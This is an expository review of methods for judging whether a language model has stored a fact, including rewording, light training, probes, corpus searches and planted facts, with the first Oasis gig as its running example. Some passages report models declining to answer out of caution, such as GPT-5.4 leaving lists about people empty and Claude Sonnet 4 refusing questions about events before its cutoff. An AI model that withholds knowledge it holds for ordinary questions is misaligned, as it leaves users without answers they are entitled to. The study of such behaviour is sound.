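Even models trained to think don't always think in the way that most helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to trivia questions for four such models. This raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while preventing the models from thinking lowered them by 6.9. The added prompt takes little effort to try, but an evaluator should first check that thinking is switched on.

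### Asking in another language

A model may answer a question correctly in one language and not in another. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) chose facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions in that language, and translated them into the other 11. The eight models they tested struggled in the other languages, even when they answered well in the original one. If a benchmark asks in English about a fact recorded mainly in Hindi, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the fact from Hindi text.

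*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) suggests a way to tell why a model answers a question correctly in one language but not in another. When asked in Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash could give the year the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, but it often got the year wrong in Hebrew. If the model can't retrieve the fact when asked in Hebrew, or misunderstands the question, its answers should be consistently off, whereas if it is only less confident in Hebrew, they should scatter around the right year. An evaluator can check this by asking the question ten or twenty times in each language and comparing the most common answers.

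When a model answers a question correctly in one language but not in another, that difference alone doesn't show why. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of regional knowledge, treats items that a model gets right only in the local language as facts it reaches more easily through that language. If a model gets an item right only in English, it may have trouble reaching the fact through the local language, or it may have a weaker command of that language.

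The language of a question can also hint at the answer. Asking about a sports organisation in Hindi makes Indian names and dates more likely, whatever the model has stored. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) notes that models can answer correctly through such statistical shortcuts, and compares performance on hard and random sets of candidate answers to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues. Most of the sources for the Oasis question are in English, so translating it is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should use those runs for other tests.

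### Worked examples and open-ended requests

Worked examples about other bands can hint at the Oasis fact, even though they can't teach it to a model. If all the answers are Manchester bands from around 1990, they point to a city and an era, which makes "Oasis" a better guess. The examples should therefore vary in place and period.

An open-ended request avoids most hints because it doesn't ask about the fact. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to list everything they knew about people, places and other subjects with Wikipedia articles, and compared the lists with facts taken from Wikipedia and the web. If a model is asked about the Boardwalk and mentions that Oasis played their first gig there, that is good evidence of recall, since nothing in the request pointed to the band.

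When a model is asked to list everything it knows about a subject, omitting a fact is very weak evidence that it doesn't know it. No model listed more than 35% of the reference facts, although much of what the models did list was accurate. The request is also vague, and a model may stop long before it has listed everything it knows. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at its lowest thinking effort and for 15 at its highest, and the share of reference facts it listed rose from 17% to 31%. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that this reflects deliberate caution about people rather than missing knowledge. More generally, a model may answer less well than its knowledge allows, for reasons unrelated to the fact.

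The form of the request matters here too. Giordano and Razniewski also tried a two-step prompt with worked examples. It first asks which kinds of fact apply to the subject, then asks for each kind separately. Llama 4 Scout's combined score for accuracy and coverage rose from 0.114 to 0.198 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did best with the simple request. The two-step prompt changed several things at once, so we can't attribute Llama 4 Scout's improvement to the examples alone.

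Some models make up facts when given open-ended requests. GPT-5.4 did so for 22 of 100 nonexistent subjects, and Llama 4 Scout for 91. An answer to an open-ended request is therefore convincing evidence of knowledge only if the model doesn't give similar answers about imaginary clubs.

A model may also have learned two accounts of a fact but give only one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. The best model gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for nearly all the rest. If a model dates the first Oasis gig to 18 August and the answer key has 14 August, the evaluator can ask whether any source gives another date. The question shouldn't mention the 14th, because the model may agree with a date just because it was suggested.

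### Light training

An evaluator who can change the model's parameters can also train it briefly on other questions and then ask again. The training leaves out the Oasis fact, because including it would teach the model the answer. Training on unrelated facts might improve the model's recall in general, so that it can give an answer it had already stored.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, which makes answers marked right more likely and answers marked wrong less likely. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, and told the models to answer without thinking. Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30% to 46%. Across the three models and three benchmarks, scores rose by an average of about 27% of their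 starting value.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied correct answers, usually helped much less than reinforcement learning. Llama's score on Natural Questions fell slightly, to 29%. PopQA was an exception, where supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 17.0% to 22.1%, almost as much as reinforcement learning did.

Before the training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Among the questions a model first got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. They take the latter as a sign that the model had stored some of these facts even though 128 attempts didn't retrieve them.

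That is plausible, but better guessing could explain some of the corrections. Training on thousands of questions also teaches a model what kinds of answer such questions usually have and how specific an answer should be. To control for this, an evaluator could test the model before and after the extra training on questions about events that happened after its original training data ended. If the score on those questions also rose, the evaluator could attribute that gain to better guessing and subtract it from the gain on the benchmark.

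When reinforcement learning doesn't improve a model's score, it is hard to tell why. On SimpleQA, where the three models began between 3.6% and 5.4%, it brought no meaningful gain. The models may lack the facts, or they may produce right answers too rarely for this kind of training to reward them. Ma and Hewitt saw a similar pattern when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason before answering trivia questions. It gained 9.9 points on the benchmark it trained on but only 0.6 on SimpleQA.

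Training can also make the recalled facts visible. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write down facts that might connect a question to its answer, then gave those facts to an untrained copy. They also supplied the untrained copy with a few related facts, after removing any that contained the answer. If the untrained copy answered correctly only with the trained copy's facts, those facts made the difference. With Qwen2.5 7B, adding them raised accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions combine two or more facts, from 32.7% to 40.9%. Using a language model as a grader, the researchers estimated that over 80% of the trained copy's facts could not have come from the supplied ones, and that more than half were facts the tested model didn't give when asked directly.

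This design shows which statement led to the right answer, but not where the statement came from. The trained copy could guess that "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", and the untrained copy would repeat the name whether or not it was a guess. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the trained copy is also a different model, because its parameters have changed. Its success is evidence about what the original had stored, but doesn't show that there was any prompt that could have gotten the original to produce the fact.

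## Looking for the fact in probabilities and internal activations

An evaluator can also look for the fact without retraining the model or waiting for it to write the answer. If the model's output probabilities are available, the evaluator can check the probability of "Oasis" as an answer to the Boardwalk question, even though the model answers "Happy Mondays". If the parameters are available too, the evaluator can examine the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Either the probabilities or the activations may contain a trace of the fact even if the model has never given it in answer to a question. However, it is hard to distinguish a trace of the fact from a trace of something that often goes with it, such as fame.

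### The probability of a candidate answer

One measure is an answer's likelihood, the probability that the model would write it after the question. Longer names tend to score lower, as they do when multiple-choice options are scored by likelihood. Taking the *n*th root of the likelihood for an answer of *n* tokens partly corrects for this. The evaluator can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the two verdicts. Researchers call the probability of the "correct" verdict P(True).

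Asking a model and measuring its probabilities can give different results, as they did in Hu and Frank's test of grammar. After similar comparisons, Hu and Levy (2023) concluded in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a poor result from asking isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule.

For facts, asking the model whether an answer is correct can work better than measuring the probability it assigns to that answer. Asking worked better in every comparison in a later study of four kinds of fact, described below, probably because the probability of a name depends on how often people write it in that form, while the model's verdict on the name depends less on its wording.

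The evaluator also needs a baseline for a likelihood. Suppose a model gives "Oasis" a probability of 2% on the Boardwalk question. The evaluator can ask the same question about ten other Manchester clubs. If "Oasis" averages 2% there too, the figure reflects only the band's fame. If it averages 0.1%, naming the Boardwalk raised the probability twentyfold, which is some evidence of a stored connection. But the model may have learned only that Oasis had something to do with the Boardwalk.

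### Hits@k

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, proposed a simpler measure, which counts how often the right answer appears among the *k* tokens that the model ranks highest:

Hits@k = (questions with a match in the top k) / (all questions).

Tao and colleagues tested nine open models on questions about general facts from DBpedia, films from IMDB and books from Goodreads. The prompt template included an instruction to say "unsure" if the model didn't know. Names often split into several tokens, so the researchers counted a token as a match if it shared at least three consecutive characters with the answer.

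On DBpedia questions about the most popular entities, Llama 3 8B answered 9.8% correctly. Its Hits@k was 48.3% for *k* = 5, 83.4% for *k* = 50 and 90.5% for *k* = 100. (The paper's text gives 57.9% for *k* = 5 on DBpedia, which is higher than any of its detailed *k* = 5 figures for that model.) Tao and colleagues infer that models store far more facts than they state.

Three shared characters is too weak a test to support that. The token "basis" would count as a match for "Oasis", and "the" would match "the Stone Roses". Qwen2 1.5B answered only 1.2% of the popular DBpedia questions correctly, yet its Hits@100 was 75.3%, and still 70.8% for the least popular entities. Calderon and colleagues found that the similarly small Gemma 3 1B encoded only about 14% of their Wikipedia facts. The facts and models differ, but such a small model seems unlikely to store 70% of obscure facts.

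Tao and colleagues point out that Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy, and they take this as a sign that Hits@k measures a real internal property. But chance matches could also change the ranking. An evaluator who uses Hits@k should measure how often the top tokens match the answer to a different question of the same type, and subtract that rate from the Hits@k score.

A second experiment gives a more believable estimate. When a model answered "unsure", the researchers discarded tokens that began with "uns", were very short or were common function words. They then added the most likely remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the popular DBpedia questions rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. This was the largest gain, and most were under five percentage points. Some of the new correct answers may be lucky guesses, as with any method that stops a model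 from declining to answer.

### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the most careful attempt to measure what they call hidden knowledge. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method *S*, which gives each candidate answer a number. For one question,

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which S ranks the correct answer higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

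In an invented example, the candidates for the Oasis question include two correct answers and three incorrect ones.

| Candidate | Correct? | Likelihood | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Mondays | No | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Oasis | Yes | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| James | No | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The Stone Roses | No | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| The band Oasis | Yes | 0.001 | 0.55 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs, and K is the fraction in which the correct answer ranks higher. By likelihood, "Oasis" ranks above James and the Stone Roses, but "the band Oasis" ranks below all three incorrect answers, so K = 2/6, or about 0.33. By the score from activations, both correct answers rank above all three incorrect ones, so K = 1, which the researchers call full knowledge. Random scores would give a K of 0.5 on average.

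Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities. The full definition also averages over rewordings of each question, but the study used one wording to save computation.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. They chose four relations whose answers are hard to guess: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question they took the greedy answer and 1,000 more sampled at temperature 1. They added the recorded answer for the 64% of questions where it wasn't among these. A larger model from another family then judged each candidate against the recorded answer.

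A trained linear probe scored the candidates from activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and a linear one multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. After the model had read a question and a candidate answer, the probe used the activations from one layer to estimate the probability that the answer was correct.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. Each question came with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled at high temperature. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of which answer is right. They also removed overlaps between the training and test facts so that the probe couldn't learn the test answers from the training data.

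The probe had a higher average K than likelihood, length-corrected likelihood and P(True) for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap between the probe and the best of the other scores was 40%. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well for Llama. If the best other score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a relative gap of 40% would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The 40% figure doesn't mean that the models stored 40% more facts than they could state.

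For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples. The share falls to 7.2% if the answer's likelihood must also be below 1%. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below about 0.3%. For these facts, a benchmark would almost certainly mark the model wrong on every run, and more sampling would be a poor way to find the fact.

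Ranking most pairs correctly is much easier than ranking the right answer first. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe ranked a correct answer first for only about half of those questions. When they added the recorded answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

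One of their examples shows how little a perfect K can require. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a likelihood of 76% as the bus's manufacturer. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so its K was 1, compared with 3/8 for likelihood and 5/8 for P(True). But it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8.0%, just above "BMW Group" at 6.5%. Preferring any answer that shares a word with the question would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly.

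### Errors made despite knowledge

Earlier work used models' answers to separate errors of ignorance from other errors. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They classed a fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared every time, and they set aside the cases in between.

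They then tested the models on the known facts with altered prompts. Some prompts only added a request for factual and precise answers, while the harshest put three wrongly answered questions before the real one. The models now got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong. Mistral 7B, for example, had placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but answered that it was in the Pacific when the prompt included a request for precision. This is direct evidence that a small change to the prompt template can make a model give a wrong answer about a fact it usually recalls.

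Next, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors on facts they had classed as missing. This difference is partly due to the labels, because they had defined a known fact as one that the model could state when prompted. Six failures are also weak evidence that a fact is missing, since Gekhman and colleagues found apparent traces of facts after 1,000 failures.

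Later studies also considered the model's certainty. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by both knowledge and certainty, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has shown that it knows the answer. If such errors occur, a model's confidence in "Happy Mondays" doesn't show that the model lacks the fact about Oasis.

### What else a probe may have learned

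A probe that ranks "Oasis" first may have learned to recognise plausible answers instead of true ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) analysed a probe trained to detect truth and found that it also responded to "normalness", such as whether a statement was statistically typical.

The design of *Inside-Out* guards fairly well against probes that rely on cues other than truth. Most earlier probing studies used artificially constructed statements, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), and made-up falsehoods can be easy to spot. Gekhman and colleagues instead took wrong answers that the model had generated itself, which were evidently plausible given its training. Their training set also paired the model's preferred answer with a randomly sampled one, so a probe could have learned merely to favour likely answers. Such a probe should have ranked answers the model never generated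 near the bottom, but the trained probe sometimes ranked them first.

A more direct control removes the information that a correct judgement needs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained probes to detect whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.962 with the premises and still 0.817 without them, which means that much of the signal came from the conclusions alone. When the invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles exchanged, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises but only 0.592 without them, so the model had to be using the premises in those cases.

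For the Oasis question, the evaluator can pair the same candidate bands with questions about other clubs. If the probe still ranks Oasis first, it is probably responding to the band's fame.

Loose association is harder to rule out. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly says Barack Obama studied in Chicago but wrongly says he was born there, because it connects him strongly with the city. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an error of association if the probabilities changed more than they did on average for correct answers.

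For Llama 3 8B, methods for detecting false answers separated these errors from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Asking which band played their *last* gig at the Boardwalk could therefore be another control for the Oasis question. If a probe gives Oasis the same high score, it has detected a connection between the band and the club, not the fact itself.

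Many probes read only the question and predict whether the model will answer correctly, so they may just detect easy questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes on a different model's activations. For two of three models, these probes did about as well on factual questions as probes trained on the model's own activations. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the questions, which could hide an advantage from using a model's own activations. On the remaining questions, that advantage was modest but consistent, at about 5%.

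*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than simple features of the prompt. Both results are a reason to distrust any probe that scores questions without comparing answers. They don't undermine the ranking in *Inside-Out*, because it compares candidate answers to the same question, and the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

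### From a readable answer to a produced one

Even a probe that responds to the right fact only shows that the model can tell the answer from others when the evaluator supplies it. Like a multiple-choice question, it tests recognition rather than recall. The comparison of the probe with likelihood and P(True) in *Inside-Out* is fair in one respect, because all three rank the same supplied candidates. The probe's advantage therefore can't come from ranking being easier than producing an answer. However, the claim that a model "knows" an answer it never generates does compare ranking with producing.

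Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the true answer in a model's activations before it appeared in the model's input. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions each and examined the activations just before the first token of the answer. They counted a wrongly answered question as readable if, in the middle and later layers, the true answer's first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind.

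They calculated these scores in three ways: by applying the model's own output step early, by applying it early after a fitted correction, and by using a trained probe. With the probe, 27% to 31% of the failures were readable, depending on the model. With an identical probe trained on randomly assigned answers, 10% to 15% were. That is about chance, since a random score beats eight others one time in nine. The real probe therefore did better than chance, but less than a third of the failures were readable with it.

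The other two methods gave 23% to 43%, but they often picked out different questions. All three methods detected the fact in only 10% to 16% of failures. Whether a model seems to contain a particular fact therefore depends a good deal on the method, so evaluators should name the method when they report a result.

A probe can also read information that the model itself never uses. To test whether the model uses it, the evaluator has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the true answer's direction from the activations of readable failures, that answer became less likely relative to its strongest competitor, whereas removing a random direction of the same size made almost no difference. So the model was using this information, though not enough to choose the true answer.

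They also found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, and copied activations from the successful run into the failing one. The first token of the right answer then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, but the difference is large enough to be good evidence that the successful format made the model compute something specific to that fact, and that the other format didn't.

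In another of their experiments, raising the true answer's support to the level typical of correct answers made its first token the top-ranked one in 83% to 92% of failures. This is less impressive than it looks, because the edit pushes the output directly towards a token the researchers chose and could presumably make a model begin a false answer too. The edit worked slightly less often on readable failures than on comparable unreadable ones. After the edit, the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of the failures, because a name's first token doesn't determine the rest.

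### How much activations add to probabilities

Several recent studies examine whether researchers need activations. Villuri and colleagues gave a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe of its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887. This difference varied too little to overcome the model's bias towards "yes". Adjusting one number, the threshold for answering "yes", raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores.

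Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output probabilities. Their evidence supports this well for their logic problems, but it doesn't explain away the gap *Inside-Out* found between its probe and scores based on output probabilities. *Inside-Out* measures that gap with K, which depends only on how a score ranks the candidate answers, so a badly placed threshold can't lower it. *Inside-Out* is weaker in another respect. Its definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but the study tried only three. A better prompt for P(True) might narrow the gap.

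A gain over likelihood alone is weaker evidence. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then used the result to score new answers. These scores beat likelihood by up to 32 points on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. But P(True) also beat likelihood throughout *Inside-Out*, so the gain doesn't show that activations hold more information than the output probabilities do. In October 2026, the title of Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues' paper was *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that they had become more doubtful.

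*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding a model's internal activations to information from its output raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where detection from the output alone was already nearly perfect.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Across language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, linear models trained on the activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. However, a region's unemployment rate, unlike a band's name, can be estimated from other things the activations reveal, such as the region's wealth. A linear model can therefore estimate the rate even if the language model never stored it.

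It therefore makes sense to start with the output probabilities, which need no training, and to compare "Oasis" with other bands and the Boardwalk with other clubs. If "Oasis" stands out in the probabilities, a probe is unnecessary. If it stands out only in the results of a probe that has passed the controls, the model probably encodes the fact, but it can't be relied on to produce it. If neither method finds the fact, it may be absent. Villuri and colleagues reached that conclusion about maze problems too long for their model to follow, where the AUC was 0.54 for the output scores and 0.58 for the probe. But a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and it can't find a fact that the activations represent only when the model is asked a different question.

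## Evidence that the fact is absent

Rewording the question, cueing the model and probing its activations all sometimes miss facts that a model has stored. If an evaluator tries all three and finds no trace of a fact, concluding that it is absent still requires evidence about whether the model could have learned it during training, and about how often the same tests detect facts that the model has stored.

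### Events after the training data ends

The strongest evidence that a model lacks a fact is that the fact postdates the model's release. A model released in 2024 can't have stored which song opened the Oasis reunion concerts of July 2025, although it might guess. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats a model's release date as a strict upper limit on how recent its knowledge can be, unless the company later adds information through hidden instructions. The "knowledge cutoff" that companies publish is less reliable, because a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

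A model can also know less about events that happened well before its published cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that the effective cutoff often differs drastically from the reported one, and differs between parts of the training data. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, graded each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find dates at which a model's average score dropped abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its published cutoff was January 2025, so a wrong answer about an event in the nearly two years before that date was more likely to reflect missing training text than the cutoff alone would suggest.

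Some of the drop in scores may come from caution. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff even if its training text covered them. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before both its developer's declared cutoff and the drop in its scores, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its scores dropped.

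Researchers can test how well a cutoff excludes later facts by training models only on old books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with text from 1700 to 1913, and compared their model with others whose cutoffs ranged from 1875 to 1930. They described historical events to each model and asked it to explain each one and give its year. No model got both right for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. When the year didn't have to be right, at most 0.9% of the answers added correct information to the description.

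The 1913 model's answers included the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both of these small leaks to later volumes of long-running serials, which the library catalogue had dated by the year the series began. The models also recalled events from before their cutoffs poorly. The best one, with a 1930 cutoff, gave the year and correct details for only 34.5% of events before that year. Since wrong answers were common on both sides of the cutoff, the fact that an event came after it is much better evidence of absence than a wrong answer is.

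### Searching the training corpus

The first Oasis gig took place in 1991, so a training cutoff can't rule out that a current model trained on modern text saw the fact. If the developers have published the training corpus, the evaluator can search it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used a public index that counts exact matches in the corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia.

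An exact count is a minimum, because the index misses any copy of a sentence that has a different quotation mark or line break. A 140-word paragraph from a novel typically returns zero matches even though the novel is in the corpus many times. A search can also return nothing because the index is offline, so Nik Khah began each batch of searches with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and accepted the results only if those words were found. For the OLMo-2 models, the index also omits the text used in a short final stage of training.

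Facts are harder to count than sentences because writers can state them in many ways. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever both of its entities appear in one sentence. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, this method would wrongly count "Oasis rehearsed at the Boardwalk" and miss "They played their first gig there in August". An evaluator who finds no matches should also search for the Gallaghers' names near the club's, and read whole documents about the club.

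If a thorough search of the training corpus finds nothing, the model probably doesn't know the fact, unless it can work it out from other facts. Finding the fact is weaker evidence that the model knows it. *AFCS* (2026) notes, about text written specifically to teach facts, that a fact's presence in the corpus doesn't guarantee that the model stores or retrieves it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of occurrences strongly predicts recall. A single mention in trillions of words is therefore a reason to lower the prior probability that the model knows the fact, though not to zero.

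When a model's training corpus is secret, how easily the model predicts a sentence about a fact is only weak evidence of whether the corpus contained that sentence. Nik Khah found that predictability separated sentences in the corpus from close variants that weren't there with an AUC of only 0.60, and it worked no better for sentences with 100 to 999 copies than for those with fewer than ten. The AUC reached 0.83 for famous lines, which had about 1,200 copies, but a model may predict these easily for reasons other than the number of copies. A sentence that the model predicts poorly may still have been in its training text.

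### Planted facts

Researchers avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing facts and adding them to the training text. They then know which facts the model was trained on, how often, and in what words.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. The models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They learned the answers for the half they had been trained on, but averaged only 9.7% accuracy on questions about the other half.

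The models could complete the biographies, so the facts were in their parameters. To find out why the models still failed questions, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail from the activations at different points in a biography. Just after the person's name, a probe predicted the employer hardly better than guessing. Its accuracy jumped to nearly 100% at the word before the employer. The model had learned the employer as the continuation of a particular passage and hadn't linked it to the name, so the name alone wasn't enough for it to answer a question.

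When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%. Probes could then predict all six details from the name. If a model had read about the first Oasis gig in only one much-copied article, it might be able to finish the article and still fail every question about the gig. The encoding tests of Calderon and colleagues reproduce the original context, so they belong in any set of tests for absence. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that even these tests can miss a fact.

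Such extreme cases are probably less common in models trained on the web. The web describes many people and events in varied ways, and giving varied biographies to some of the invented people also helped the model answer questions about the others.

Later studies moved closer to ordinary training. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) injected passages about fictional entities into a model's training partway through and tracked how the model learned and forgot them. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) published *FictionalQA*, a set of documents and questions about invented events for experiments of this kind. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted biographies and other passages, each a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256.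 After training on 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when given most of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name.

The same study shows that a model can lose a fact that appeared in its training data. When the researchers inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained them, even though a search of the corpus would have found every copy.

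Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared recall with recognition in eight open models. They trained the models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. All the models learned to confirm a correct answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged recall much more than recognition. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

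GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the correct score half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Open questions alone will therefore miss many facts that a model has partly learned or partly forgotten, so a set of tests should also include recognition tests with both true and false candidates.

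### Wrong answers that scatter

If a model knows nothing about the Boardwalk, its answers over many runs should spread across bands that would fit any Manchester club. This scatter is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, because a model that has stored the fact but can't retrieve it may guess in the same way. A lack of scatter doesn't show that the fact is present either, since a model without it may repeat one wrong answer on every run.

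Scattered answers are more informative when compared with answers about a club that doesn't exist. The evaluator can ask the question 100 times about the Boardwalk and 100 times about an invented Manchester club. Suppose "Happy Mondays" comes up six times for the first and seven for the second, and the counts for other bands are just as close. Then the answers contain no sign that the model associates the Boardwalk with any band. If "James" comes up 30 times for the real club and four for the invented one, the model has some information about the Boardwalk, though perhaps not the fact in question.

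For dates and numbers, the evaluator can also look at where the answers fall. If a model is asked repeatedly for the date of the first Oasis gig and gives different days in August 1991, it has evidently stored part of the answer. If its answers range from 1985 to 1995, it may know only roughly when the band was active.

### When a model reports that it doesn't know

A refusal is evidence that a model lacks a fact only if the model refuses more often when it lacks the fact than when it has it. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured how often a model refuses when it lacks the fact, using 3,000 questions, 750 of each type in the table.

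| Question type | What the question asks for | Correct answers given without qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | A detail about an invented person, organisation, place, concept or work | Impossible by design |
| Event after the cutoff | Something that became true after the model's training data ended | 4.8% |
| Obscure fact | A true but rarely mentioned fact | 23.6% |
| Withheld value | A detail blacked out of a document in the prompt | Impossible by design |

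The study analysed 14 models, all answering without reasoning first. A program classified each response as a refusal, a hedged answer, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong answer. The share of refusals and hedged answers, called restraint, ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4o mini to 86.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The program probably undercounted restraint, since its figures on a sample of 560 responses were about 14 percentage points lower than those based on human labels.

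Şenol and colleagues also combined restraint, avoidance of unqualified false answers and accuracy of stated confidence into one score. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.81, with the four Claude models highest. Scoring well evidently takes more than finding an answer in a text. GPT-5.4 mini answered all 259 questions correctly when the blacked-out details were restored, but ranked twelfth of the 14 models.

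Those restored documents also show that restraint can be selective. Across all the models, 96.6% of responses showed restraint when the detail was missing, and 99.2% were correct when it was there. But the study had no matching answerable questions for the other three types, which concern stored knowledge, so a high rate of refusal on invented people could come from either detecting that a fact is missing or a general tendency not to answer.

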